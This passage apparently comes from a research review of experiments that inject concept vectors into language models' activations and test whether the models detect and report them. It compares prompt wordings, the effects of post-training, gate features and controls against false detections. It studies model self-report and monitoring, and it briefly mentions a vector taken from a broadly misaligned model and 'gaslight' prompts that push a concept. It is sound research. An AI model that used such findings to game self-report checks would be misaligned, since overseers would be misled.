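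The logit lens and the answer probabilities are closer to the model's behaviour than a probe is, because they use the model's own scoring step. But a signal that points towards "yes" may still not affect the answer. Macar and colleagues selected the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" in Gemma3-27B under injection. Resetting them didn't meaningfully change the detection rate, and copying their injected values into control trials produced almost no detections.

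The features that promote "No" affect detection. Detection fell when the researchers reset these features, and rose to as much as 25% when they copied the features' injected values into trials with no injection. An experimenter who looked only for features that promote "Yes" would have found the wrong ones.

The best way to test whether a model uses a signal is to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't do this for the late "yes" signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One way to do it would be to undo the last layers' reduction of "yes" and compare injected trials with controls. Controls also have some "yes" signal around layer 60, so false positives might rise too.

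### Results for and against the "bad prompt" objection

The objection predicts a different result for each kind of measurement. The table assumes that the model denied the injection but a probe still found a trace of it at the last token before the answer.

| Measurement | Supports the objection | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | It rises above controls, and the concepts with the largest rises are the ones a better prompt recovers | It doesn't rise above controls, even with other wordings |
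| Logit lens | Injected trials show more "yes" than controls, and changing that signal changes the answer | No layer shows a difference, or changing the signal has no effect on the answer |
| Choice between passages | The model chooses well, and another yes-or-no question gets equally good results | The model chooses at chance, or chooses well but no yes-or-no question gets a report |
| Forced identification | Little, because the model can name a concept without having detected the injection | Little, because the model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept |

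In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the late-layer signal and the success of the pro-introspection document support the "bad prompt" objection, because they suggest that the model could report a detection that the original question failed to elicit. The evidence for Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B is weaker. The lens shows a "yes" signal on trials where the models denied detecting anything, but this doesn't show that a different question would have led them to report it.

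Finding none of these signals would be weaker evidence against the objection than finding one would be for it, because the lens tests for particular words and the model could represent a detection in some other form. The case that the model lacks access to the injected concept is strongest when the probability of "yes", the lens and the forced choices all show no sign of detection across several wordings, while a probe can still identify the concept.

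## Denials learned in training

A new prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If training has taught a model to answer "no" to any question about its own thoughts, an experimenter could try dozens of wordings and get a denial every time, even if the model has access to the injected state.

The "bad prompt" objection is hardest to refute when it attributes denials to training, because failing to find a better prompt is then no longer evidence against it. This version can instead be tested by making a small change to the model's weights. If a learned habit is suppressing accurate reports, the change should turn denials into accurate reports without producing detections on control trials.

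### Before and after post-training

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text and produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one of them marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

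loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(*a*) / π₀(*a*) ) − log( π(*b*) / π₀(*b*) ) ] )

Here *a* is the better answer and *b* the worse one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this stage of training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given gap between the answers matters. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Imitation, by contrast, doesn't use a worse answer.

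Base models don't habitually deny injections. When Macar and colleagues gave Lindsey's script to the base version of Gemma3-27B, it claimed an injected thought on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4. This is a null result because the model answered "yes" about as often with an injection as without one. The post-trained model made no false claims and detected 38% of injections. Post-training therefore removed the unfounded "yes" answers and made the remaining ones depend on the injection.

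To find out when this change happens, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each training stage. The base and supervised fine-tuned copies often produced false positives on control trials. The copy from after DPO was the first with almost no false positives and some real detection. The researchers then ran their own versions of the training on 5,000 preference pairs. The table shows the hit rate minus the false-positive rate at layer 25 and strength 4.

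| Model or training | *H* − *F*, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Published copy after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Published copy after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO applied to the fine-tuned copy | +14.4 |
| The same, leaving π₀ out of the loss | +12.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| Imitation of the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
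| DPO with "better" and "worse" swapped | −21.8 |

Comparing better answers with worse ones seems to be what helps, since imitating the same better answers didn't help. The negative figures are harder to interpret because injections can garble a model's answers, and the grader counted garbled answers as "no". Some of the difference may therefore reflect incoherence.

The subject of the training examples mattered less. Preference pairs from any one of eight areas, including code, mathematics and science, produced a positive difference, though the difference for safety examples was only 3.8 points, with a margin of error of 2.7. The ability doesn't seem to depend on examples about a model's own thoughts. Macar and colleagues did not find out why preference training has this effect. Preference training can't explain all of Gemma's performance either. Their best DPO run on the Gemma base model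 reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the finished model.

Lindsey also found that no base model he tested scored above zero once he subtracted false positives. But his score requires the model to name the concept as well as detect it, so the Gemma result, which compares detection alone, is better evidence.

Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" models, which share their base models with the ordinary Claude models but which Anthropic post-trained differently to minimise refusals. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had significantly more hits than false positives. Some of the other helpful-only models mostly gained false positives. When the helpful-only Opus 4 claimed to detect a thought that no one had injected, it most often named "apple" or "elephant".

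Not all the helpful-only models improved, so a habit of refusing probably isn't the only thing hiding accurate reports. In some models, the helpful-only training may have removed useful caution along with the refusals. That training also put less emphasis on honesty, which could explain some of the false positives. The ordinary versions of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 performed best overall, so post-training that teaches refusals doesn't always prevent detection.

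### How the default "no" works

The finished Gemma3-27B answers "no" by default, and an injection has to overcome that default. Macar and colleagues traced this to features, which are parts of the model's computation that respond to recognisable patterns. The features that promote "No", which they call gates, are most active when there is no injection. In ordinary text, the most influential gate, in layer 45, responds to words leading up to an emphatic refusal, such as "can't say no" or "oh no".

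The path from an injection to a "yes" has three steps:

1. The injected vector activates features in the layers just after the injection, which the researchers call evidence carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to more general patterns, such as interjections.
2. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which are in layers 45 to 61 of the model's 62.
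3. If the gates become quiet enough, the default "no" gives way and the model can report an injected thought.

A simplified formula for one gate is:

*g* = max( 0, *g*₀ − Σ *w*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ )

An injection quietens the gate by activating carriers that suppress it. Each carrier's contribution is the extra activity the injection causes in it, multiplied by how strongly it suppresses the gate. If the sum of these contributions is too small, the gate stays active and the model denies the injection. Different carriers respond to opposite directions, so a vector and its reverse can both quieten the gate. This may explain why Lindsey's reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals.

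At strength 4, resetting all the carriers for the layer-45 gate raised its activity from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. The carriers had been reducing the gate's activity by roughly half or more, even for "monuments", a concept the model did not detect.

Weak suppression of this gate explains only a little of why the model detects some concepts less often than others. Across the 500 concepts, the gate's activity correlated with the detection rate at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. There are many gates, and together they could explain more.

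The gates seem to come largely from post-training. In the base model, the layer-45 gate responded much less clearly to injections. The researchers found the features with a tool trained on the finished model, which may describe the base model less well, but a test without that tool gave a similar result. They replaced the output of layer 45's feed-forward component, which processes each token separately, with its average from runs without an injection. This reduced the finished model's detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. No single component had a comparable effect in the base model.

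A learned default of this kind could also cause the late drop in the "yes" signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, though nobody has traced that drop to gates. A background document was enough to overcome the "no" in that model. A prompt can help if it lowers the gates' starting activity or strengthens the carriers' response, but there may be models in which no wording does either well enough.

### Signs of under-reporting

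Macar and colleagues report that weakening Gemma3-27B's refusal behaviour raised its detection rate at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

This may not mean that the model became better at distinguishing injected trials from controls. If its original false-positive rate was really 0.1%, which an experiment could easily record as zero, *d*′ went from 1.85 to 1.81 while *c* fell from 2.16 to 0.55. In that case, the model's sensitivity stayed about the same and it became much more willing to say "yes". If the original rate was 0.5%, *d*′ rose from 1.34 to 1.81, so its sensitivity improved. The 0.1% case fits the "bad prompt" objection especially well.

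The gates kept their usual pattern after this change, so they aren't just part of the refusal behaviour. Gemma appears to have learned at least two tendencies that make it less likely to say "yes": a default "no" that injections can suppress, and a broader one connected with refusals.

In another experiment, the researchers targeted the denial of inner states directly by training five finished models on about 1,000 preference pairs in which the better answer affirmed having inner states and the worse one denied it. At strength 2, this improved discrimination in four of the five models. A gentler version, in which the better answer said that something in the model plays the same role as a human feeling, improved it in all five. False positives stayed near zero.

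Two comparisons suggest the content of the answers mattered more than their style. Training the models to write emotionally led to many more false positives, and training them to sound tentative had no effect. A model that had only learned to agree with claims about its mind should also have claimed injections on control trials.

The largest reported gain came from a single trained vector, which Macar and colleagues added to Gemma on every trial, alongside any injected concept vector. They trained it on 400 concepts so that Gemma would answer "yes" and name the concept on injected trials, and answer "no" on controls. On 100 held-out concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

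A gain of 74.7 points is possible only if the model originally detected at most about 25% of the injections in that comparison, so the baseline can't be the 38% average that Gemma reached at its best settings. The vector seems to have helped most where the model had been missing most injections.

Ferrara found that removing a learned denial did not help one model name injected feelings. He tested Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter, a small set of added weights, that another research group had trained to remove the model's habit of saying that an AI has no feelings. The adapter made the model more likely to say that it had been pushed in some non-emotional way, even on trials without an injection. The model still didn't name the injected pain, sadness or fear.

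Ferrara's test was harder than a yes-or-no question because the model had to choose the right emotion from a list. In the main experiment, he also stopped injecting before he asked the question. The result shows that a trained denial isn't always the only obstacle to a report, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can detect an injection without identifying the emotion.

### Training a model to detect injections

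Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to detect and name injected concepts, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. They injected each vector only at the last token before the answer. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Training Introspective Behavior*, so the two versions are not independent results.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named correctly after training |
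|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models claimed an injection on a trial without one. With 125 such trials per model, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

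The models had learned to recognise a particular kind of vector. The researchers tested the trained Gemma 2 9B on vectors of the same length that were built in other ways. They measured how closely each one matched the direction of the training vector, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

| How the experimenters built the vector | Similarity to the training vector | Detection |
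|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Part of this narrowness comes from the training. In an eighth of the training trials, the vectors were random and the correct answer was "no". The models therefore learned to deny some real disturbances, so their failure to report random vectors doesn't show that they couldn't detect them. The vectors with low similarity may also fail to represent the concept, in which case a denial would be correct under the definition in Lindsey's script.

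Training also changed much more than the models' reports. Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the effect of the adapter by a tenth kept detection at 100% and recovered some of the loss. With changes this large, comparing the model before and after training doesn't isolate the effect of removing a denial.

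### Was the access revealed or created?

If a model denies every injection until extra training makes it report most of them, the original denials have two possible explanations. The training may have removed an obstacle to reporting a state the model could already access, in which case the denials were failures of elicitation. Or it may have built a connection between the state and the answer, in which case the model lacked access before the extra training and its denials correctly reflected that.

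Wine tasting presents a similar problem. A novice can't identify a grape variety, but can after taking a course. The relevant chemicals were affecting the novice's tongue before the course too, but that doesn't mean the novice could already tell the grapes apart.

The case for creation is that a model could learn to detect injections without any earlier ability to do so. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show why with a simple statistical model. Suppose activations at the injection point normally vary from prompt to prompt around an average μ, and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. The best detector for a known vector *v* calculates a score and answers "yes" when it passes a cut-off:

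*s* = *v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*′ − μ)

The detector's ability to distinguish injected trials from controls is:

*d*′ = *α* · √( *v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v* )

An injection is easy to detect when it is large compared with the normal variation in its direction. For example, a vector of length 10 gives a *d*′ of 2 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2 if activations in its direction normally have a standard deviation of 5 and vary independently of the other directions. If the standard deviation is 50, *d*′ is only 0.2 and 0.4 at those strengths.

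The calculation requires only that the activations contain the information. The untrained model doesn't need to calculate *s* or anything like it, because training can teach it to. A model trained this way could contain the equivalent of a probe connected to its answer. High accuracy after training would then support only the same conclusion as a successful probe, which is that the injection left a usable trace.

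The single trained vector is better evidence than an adapter that access was already there. The vector is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether the experimenter has injected a concept or which one. The differences in the answers must therefore come from how the original weights process the injection. An adapter changes the weights themselves, so training one could create a new detector.

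The vector also improved detection of concepts injected in layers after the one where Macar and colleagues added it, and it didn't fundamentally change which injection layers worked. They conclude that it mainly amplifies an existing ability. But it also changed how the model reached its answer, with the main gate becoming less active and features in layers 58 to 61 contributing more. The vector may let the injection bypass the default "no", or it may connect the injection to the answer by a route the model wouldn't normally use.

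The ability the vector elicited was also narrow. It reduced Gemma's detection of text that someone else had written into its side of the conversation from 36.3% to 16.1%. When hints changed the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, it acknowledged them in its reasoning 21.5% of the time, down from 37.5%. These results don't rule out that the model already had access to injected concepts, but they are evidence against the vector making it more introspective in general.

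Training on some concepts and testing on others is a useful check, but the new vectors are usually made the same way as the old ones, so a model that had only learned in training to detect vectors of that kind would also pass. The adapter results show this, since success on new concepts disappeared when the vectors pointed in very different directions. When Ferrara's trained models failed to name new states, they mostly answered "nothing" or gave the label of a similar state from training.

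Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the two interpretations:

| Evidence | Suggests the access was already there | Suggests training created it |
|---|---|---|
| What training has to change | A constant vector is enough | Only changes to the weights work |
| New concepts | The model reports concepts absent from training | It reports only the trained ones |
| New kinds of vector | It can report the kinds that untrained models sometimes detect, including reversed ones | It reports only vectors close to those in training |
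| Location in the network | The same layers and features matter before and after | Different ones become important |

For Gemma3-27B, the constant vector and the transfer to new concepts favour the view that access existed before training, while the evidence on location is mixed. In the models with detection adapters, training probably created at least the last part of the route from injection to report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that Gemma 2 9B transforms injected vectors in a similarly predictable way before and after training. But when they injected the untrained model's final direction into the trained model, it did not trigger a report. They conclude that training redirected an existing computation. Since any injection has predictable effects on later layers, that computation is weak evidence that the untrained model had introspective access.

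Ordinary post-training raises the same question at an earlier stage. The conference abstract of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes introspection as "largely elicited by post-training", which suggests that the base model already had the ability. The full paper instead favours the view that post-training developed the gates. This difference matters less for interpreting a finished model's denials than whether that model had access when the experimenter asked.

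A test on a different task would give stronger evidence than a test on new concepts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes training a small model to say which of ten sentences contains an injected vector, then testing it on comparing injection strengths, which it was not trained to do. Success on the second task would show that the model had learned more than a mapping from locations to numbers, though training could still have created the ability used in both tasks.

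Experimenters could also measure the hidden "yes" signal for each concept before any training, then train the model on other concepts. If the concepts with the strongest hidden signals become reportable first, and at strengths where the original model always denied them, training probably revealed detection that was already happening. But those concepts' vectors might simply be easier to detect, so the experimenters would need to compare concepts that an outside probe can decode equally well.

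## Telling a better prompt from one that manufactures detections

An experimenter who keeps rewording a question until the model says "yes" may have found a better question. They may also have found one that produces a "yes" whether or not the model has detected anything. Each of these controls can expose a different kind of false detection:

| Control | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Control trials with the new prompt | The wording alone makes the model say "yes" |
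| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | The injection changes the model's answers to all questions |
| Noise of the same length as the concept vector | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| A question that names the wrong concept | The model can't tell which concept the experimenter injected |
| A reversed question | The injection favours the word "yes" |
| Another way to mention the concept | The model says "yes" because that lets it talk about the concept |
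| A prompt that pushes a concept, with no injection | The model says "yes" to anything unusual |

### Control trials

Control trials, in which no thought is injected, show how often the wording alone produces a "yes". With the pro-introspection document, Llama-3.3-70B reported an injected thought on 97% of them.

Trials without an injection can't reveal a side effect of the injection, such as making the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To detect that, the experimenter also has to inject the vector while asking an unrelated question, such as whether the Earth is flat, as Lindsey did.

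### Why the same shift can be invisible or large

Percentages are a poor way to compare two questions. A better measure is the logit difference, *L*, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If the model can give only those two answers, then:

*P*("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

Suppose an injection raises *L* by 4. The effect on the probability depends on where *L* started:

| *L* before | *P*("yes") before | *L* after | *P*("yes") after | Change |
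|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | −6 | 0.25% | 0.24 points |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 50% | 48.2 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 2 | 88.1% | 76.2 points |
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 98.2% | 48.2 points |

An injection that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question can create a false detection. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" start at −10 for a question about whether the Earth is flat and at −4 for a question about injected thoughts, and the injection adds 4 to both. The model will then claim an injected thought half the time but say that the Earth is flat only about once in 400 answers. The injection will seem to have affected only the introspection question, although it shifted the log-odds equally for both.

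It can also hide a real detection. Suppose the introspection question starts at −10, and the injection adds 4 to it but nothing to the factual question. The effect is specific to introspection, but almost every written answer will still be a denial.

A new prompt can make a hidden effect visible just by raising the starting log-odds of "yes". If an injection adds 4 to the log-odds and the new prompt raises the introspection question's starting point from −10 to −4, the hit rate rises from 0.25% to 50%, while the false-positive rate rises only to 1.8%. Whether the prompt is better or manufactures detections depends on how the injection affects unrelated questions that also start at −4. If it adds 4 to those as well, the "yes" answers are not evidence of detection.

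### Drift towards uncertainty

Victor Godet, a physicist at the French research organisation CNRS, found this problem in small open models. In *Introspection or confusion?*, he added the "all caps" vector at the last token of the prompt and asked Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters) whether it detected an injected thought and, separately, whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. *L* varied with layer and strength in much the same way for both questions. At a strength of about 6, the model said "yes" to the injected thought and "no" to the sum, so anyone who tested only that strength could have mistaken the result for introspection. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way.

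Godet suggests that disturbing a model tends to pull *L* towards zero, making it less sure of any answer, so an answer that starts as a firm "no" moves towards "yes". A reader who repeated his test on two Gemma 2 models, using vectors like Lindsey's, got mixed results. Answers to the introspection and control questions moved separately with "sandwich" but nearly together with "water". These are only a few examples from a comment, but they suggest that the result may vary by concept.

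*Introspection or entropy?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, tests the idea on 14 open models from five families. It uses 50 concepts, seven layers per model and five injection strengths. It compares the question "Did you detect an injected thought?" with factual questions whose answer is no, and calculates a score from the change in *L*:

introspection score = change for the detection question − change for the factual questions

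A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score. The average was +0.013 logits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163, so on average the injections moved both kinds of question by about the same amount. But scores differed widely between models. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83.

The interval is too narrow to describe open models in general. Based on those four scores alone, an interval for the average across models would extend at least one logit in each direction. The scores also average over every layer and strength, including settings where a model that can detect injections might miss them.

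In the study's plot of each question's shift against its starting point, the questions with the firmest "no" move furthest towards "yes", as Godet's explanation predicts. This makes the introspection scores hard to interpret. Suppose an injection shrinks every *L* by 40%, the detection question starts at −3 and the factual questions start at −10. The detection question moves by 1.2 and the factual questions by 4.0, so the score is 1.2 − 4.0 = −2.8. A model could get that score only because it was surer of its answers to the factual questions than of its answer to the detection question. A positive score could arise in the same way if the detection question started further from zero than the factual questions. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing unrelated questions that start at about the same *L* as the detection question.

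### Pearson-Vogel's reply

In a reply to *Introspection or entropy?*, Pearson-Vogel noted that its experiments keep the vector active while the model answers, whereas hers remove it before the question. She argued that adding a vector introduces noise along with the concept, and that leaving it active probably explains much of the uncertainty in the model's answers. She added that an active vector makes the model more likely to name the concept, so a correct name is not evidence of introspection.

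The study agrees with her second point and calls the effect "concept leakage". Her reply therefore limits how far the study's results apply to her method, but not to Lindsey's, which keeps the vector active as the study does. Removing the vector doesn't rule out drift, since the altered cache could still make a model less certain.

### Questions the model is unsure about

*Latent Introspection* includes four kinds of unrelated question. These are the changes in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's probability of "yes" under the literal framing:

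| Question | Example | *P*("yes") without an injection | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "no" (16 questions) | Is Australia larger than Asia? | About 0% | Under 0.2 points |
| Clear "yes" (8) | Is the Earth a planet? | About 100% | Under 0.2 points |
| No agreed answer (6) | Is a calzone a pizza? | About 50% | 8.0 points |
| Common misconceptions (4) | Do snakes have eyelids? | Unreliable | 25.8 points |
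| Injected thought, with the pro-introspection document | | 0.8% | 39.1 points |

The tiny changes on clear questions are weaker evidence than they look. The document raised the effect of an injection on the detection question to about 4.4 logits. The same shift on a factual question that started below about −10.6 logits would change its probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The questions with no agreed answer are a better test for a general push towards "yes", because small shifts in *L* are easy to see near 50%, where 8 percentage points is only about 0.3 logits. But some of the six questions could have moved up and others down, and a drift towards uncertainty would not move a question already at 50%.

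The best evidence against drift comes from comparing the detection question with and without the document. *L* starts at −6.2 without the document and −4.8 with it, so drift should move *L* further without the document. Instead, *L* shifted by 0.4 without it and 4.4 with it. The document's length doesn't explain this, since the equally long mock Latin had much less effect.

The misconception questions are still a reason for caution, because in several conditions their answers shifted more than the answer to the introspection question did, though not with the pro-introspection document. An average change of 25.8 points over four questions also means that the answers to at least two of them changed. One of the four asks whether the model can remember previous conversations, which is about the model itself, so the set doesn't test only factual uncertainty.

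Unrelated questions also helped Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid a false claim of detection. They injected a vector representing the difference between the ordinary model and a version that narrow training had made broadly misaligned. The model's responses to the introspection question shifted towards "yes" by an average of 2.0 points, but its responses to the questions with no agreed answer shifted by 16.6 points, so the researchers did not count the result as detection.

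### Noise of the same length

Replacing the concept vector with random noise tests whether any disturbance of that size makes the model say "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, noise had a clear effect under only one prompt, which combined the vague framing with the poetic document. Reporting only the increase from concept vectors under that prompt would have overstated how much of the increase depended on the concept.

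Passing this test doesn't prove that the model detected a concept, because a noise vector of the same length as the concept vector may disturb the later layers less. Experimenters could make the test stricter by increasing the noise until it changes the model's answers to unrelated questions as much as the concept vector does, then asking the model about injected thoughts. The vector for another concept is also a useful comparison, because it is more likely than random noise to affect the layers that process meaning.

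### Naming the wrong concept

If a model knows which concept the experimenter injected, it should say "yes" when asked about that concept and "no" when asked about another. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by asking, for example, whether the model detected a thought about oceans. The experimenter injects the vector for oceans, the vector for a very different concept such as masquerades, or nothing. For each concept in the question, the mismatched concepts are the five whose vectors are least similar to its own.

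Injecting the wrong concept moved the answer towards "yes" about as much as injecting the right one, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the 14 models. The study concludes that the models do not internally represent the injected concept as their own state, and that their "yes" answers are a generic response to a disturbance.

The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. As Lederman and Mahowald argue, a model may detect that something has changed without being able to identify what. It would then say "yes" when asked about the wrong concept, because it had detected a change and the question supplied a name for it. The test is therefore strong evidence against identification but only weak evidence against detection.

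An experimenter should report results for naming the injected concept separately from results for detecting an injection. If a new prompt helps the model say that something was injected but not which concept, it may still have revealed a real detection. Without the naming test, the experimenter might wrongly claim that the model also had access to the concept.

### Reversing the question

The experimenter can also ask, "Was this a control trial?" The correct answer after an injection is now "no", so a general push towards "yes" would make the model's answers worse. *Introspection or entropy?* reverses the factual questions as well, asking for instance whether the Earth is round. The possible explanations predict different shifts:

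| Explanation | "Did you detect an injected thought?" | "Was this a control trial?" | "Is the Earth flat?" | "Is the Earth round?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" | Towards "yes" |
| Drift towards uncertainty | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" |
| Detection alone | Towards "yes" | Towards "no" | No change | No change |

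The table applies when the model, without an injection, answers "no" to the first and third questions and "yes" to the other two. Reversing only the introspection question would reveal a push towards "yes" but would not distinguish drift from detection.

The results were mixed. In Qwen-235B, both reversed questions moved towards "no", which fits drift. In Gemma-1B, both moved towards "yes". Qwen-14B became much more likely to say that an injected trial was a control trial, even though its factual answers moved towards "no". In Mistral-123B, the introspection question moved towards "no" while the factual question moved towards "yes". Neither a general push nor drift easily explains that combination, and detection predicts the move towards "no" on the introspection question. But this is one model out of 14, and the study suggests that the reversed question, which mentions a control trial and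 no injection, may confuse models.

Once the study accounts for each question's starting point, most of the irregularities disappear, and large values of *L* in either direction tend to shrink. This supports drift as a general effect of these injections, but doesn't show that drift is the only effect in every model.

### Another way to mention the concept

A model might also say "yes" because that answer lets it talk about the injected concept. This is an example of causal bypassing, which Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. In causal bypassing, an intervention changes a model's internal state and also makes its report accurate, but the report doesn't depend on that state. For example, training a model to take risks might separately teach it to describe itself as a risk-taker. The description would be true, but the model wouldn't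 have produced it by examining its own tendencies.

Morris and Plunkett first argued that Lindsey's detection question avoids this problem. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with injections, so it seemed unlikely to directly make a model report one. They thought the naming question was much more vulnerable, because the vector could supply the name.

A vector for bread might make a model say "yes" because that is a natural way to introduce bread. A commenter called Derek made this objection with a story about a playwright who has bet that they can work the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks if the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say "yes" so that the patient can describe seeing an aardvark. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post accepting that the detection question might not avoid the problem.

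Lindsey addressed this objection with a variant that invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice after a "no", and Opus 4.1's success rate hardly changed. Accepting only "yes" or "no" gives the model no chance to mention the concept, though it might still choose the answer that fits the sentence it would normally write next.

Asking about the wrong concept is another check. If a model is inclined to talk about oceans, saying "yes" when asked about a thought of masquerades doesn't help it do so. In *Introspection or entropy?*, the answer shifted towards "yes" as much with the wrong concept as with the right one, so an inclination to talk about the concept probably doesn't explain the shifts in those models.

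An injected concept can also make a model deny the injection without introspecting. The reader who tested Gemma 2 in the comments on *Introspection or confusion?* found that a vector for "bomb" moved the answer from its baseline towards "no", and suspected that safety training was the cause. If so, the model might deny the injection because of its associations with bombs, whether or not it had detected anything. A vector for "confusion" moved the answers to the introspection and control questions together. Experimenters should therefore check whether a result depends on concepts related to refusal, doubt or agreement.

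### Injections and misleading prompts

Even a model that passes all these tests might be detecting only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) test this by trying to produce a similar effect with words. In their "gaslight" trials, they inject nothing and instead begin the prompt with a long series of instructions about a concept. They tell the model, for instance, that it is obsessed with sushi and must bring sushi into every response. The rest of the prompt explains the experiment.

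Singh and colleagues tested five open models on 32 concepts: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In most models, they added each concept vector only while the model read the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" In Gemma, they kept injecting during the answer. They searched over layers and strengths and reported the setting at which each model detected injections most accurately.

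In the two-way version, the model could say only that the researcher had injected a thought or had not. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely claimed injections on control trials and detected some real ones, but they also reported injections on gaslight trials. This table gives the share of "injected" answers for the other three models:

| Model | Control | Injection | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
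| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma claimed an injection much more often when the prompt told it to talk about a concept than when the researchers had injected one. If the experiment had included only control and injection trials, Gemma would have looked modestly successful, with no false positives.

Another possible explanation for Qwen2.5-72B's null result is that the vectors injected into its middle layers were too weak to affect its answer. Singh and colleagues scaled them to length 1 and multiplied them by at most 8. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got much better results from this model with a background document, but they also injected into 28 layers at once.

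In the three-way version, the model could also say that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. No model reliably separated the two kinds of intervention. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers when the experiment was set out as a conversation:

| Type of trial | "Control" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
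|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslight | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model blamed the prompt for injections almost as often as it identified them correctly. But the model did show a slight ability to tell injection trials from gaslight trials. When it said something had happened, it chose "injection" 52% of the time on injection trials and 38% of the time on gaslight trials. However, results varied widely between concepts, and this was the best of many settings.

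These results are good evidence that a "yes" to the two-way question need not mean that a model has detected a change to its activations, but weaker evidence that the model lacks introspective access. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that altering the input also alters the model's internal state, so a model might have access to that state and still be wrong about its source. When an altered input makes a model represent sushi, the only accurate answer the two-way question allows is that nobody injected anything.

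The three-way gaslight trials are also a weak test of introspection, because a model could find the correct answer by reading the instructions about sushi in the prompt. When Llama 3.1 70B labeled 55% of these trials as controls, it was therefore failing to apply the task instructions, and the same difficulty may have affected its answers on injection trials. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the two-way version is not enough to show introspection, and they say that training could probably teach models to distinguish the two interventions.

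In his earlier experiments, Godet explained the "yes" answers as noise. He later tried asking where an injection had happened, which avoids a yes-or-no answer, and this worked better than he expected. He now thinks that small models may be able to introspect but be unwilling or unable to put it into words, which is a version of the "bad prompt" objection.

### Comparing the old and new prompts

To find out whether a new prompt improves detection, an experimenter can compare how much it changes the effect of an injection on the detection question and on unrelated questions. If Δ is the change in *L* when the vector is added, then:

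gain = [ Δ(new, detection) − Δ(new, unrelated) ] − [ Δ(old, detection) − Δ(old, unrelated) ]

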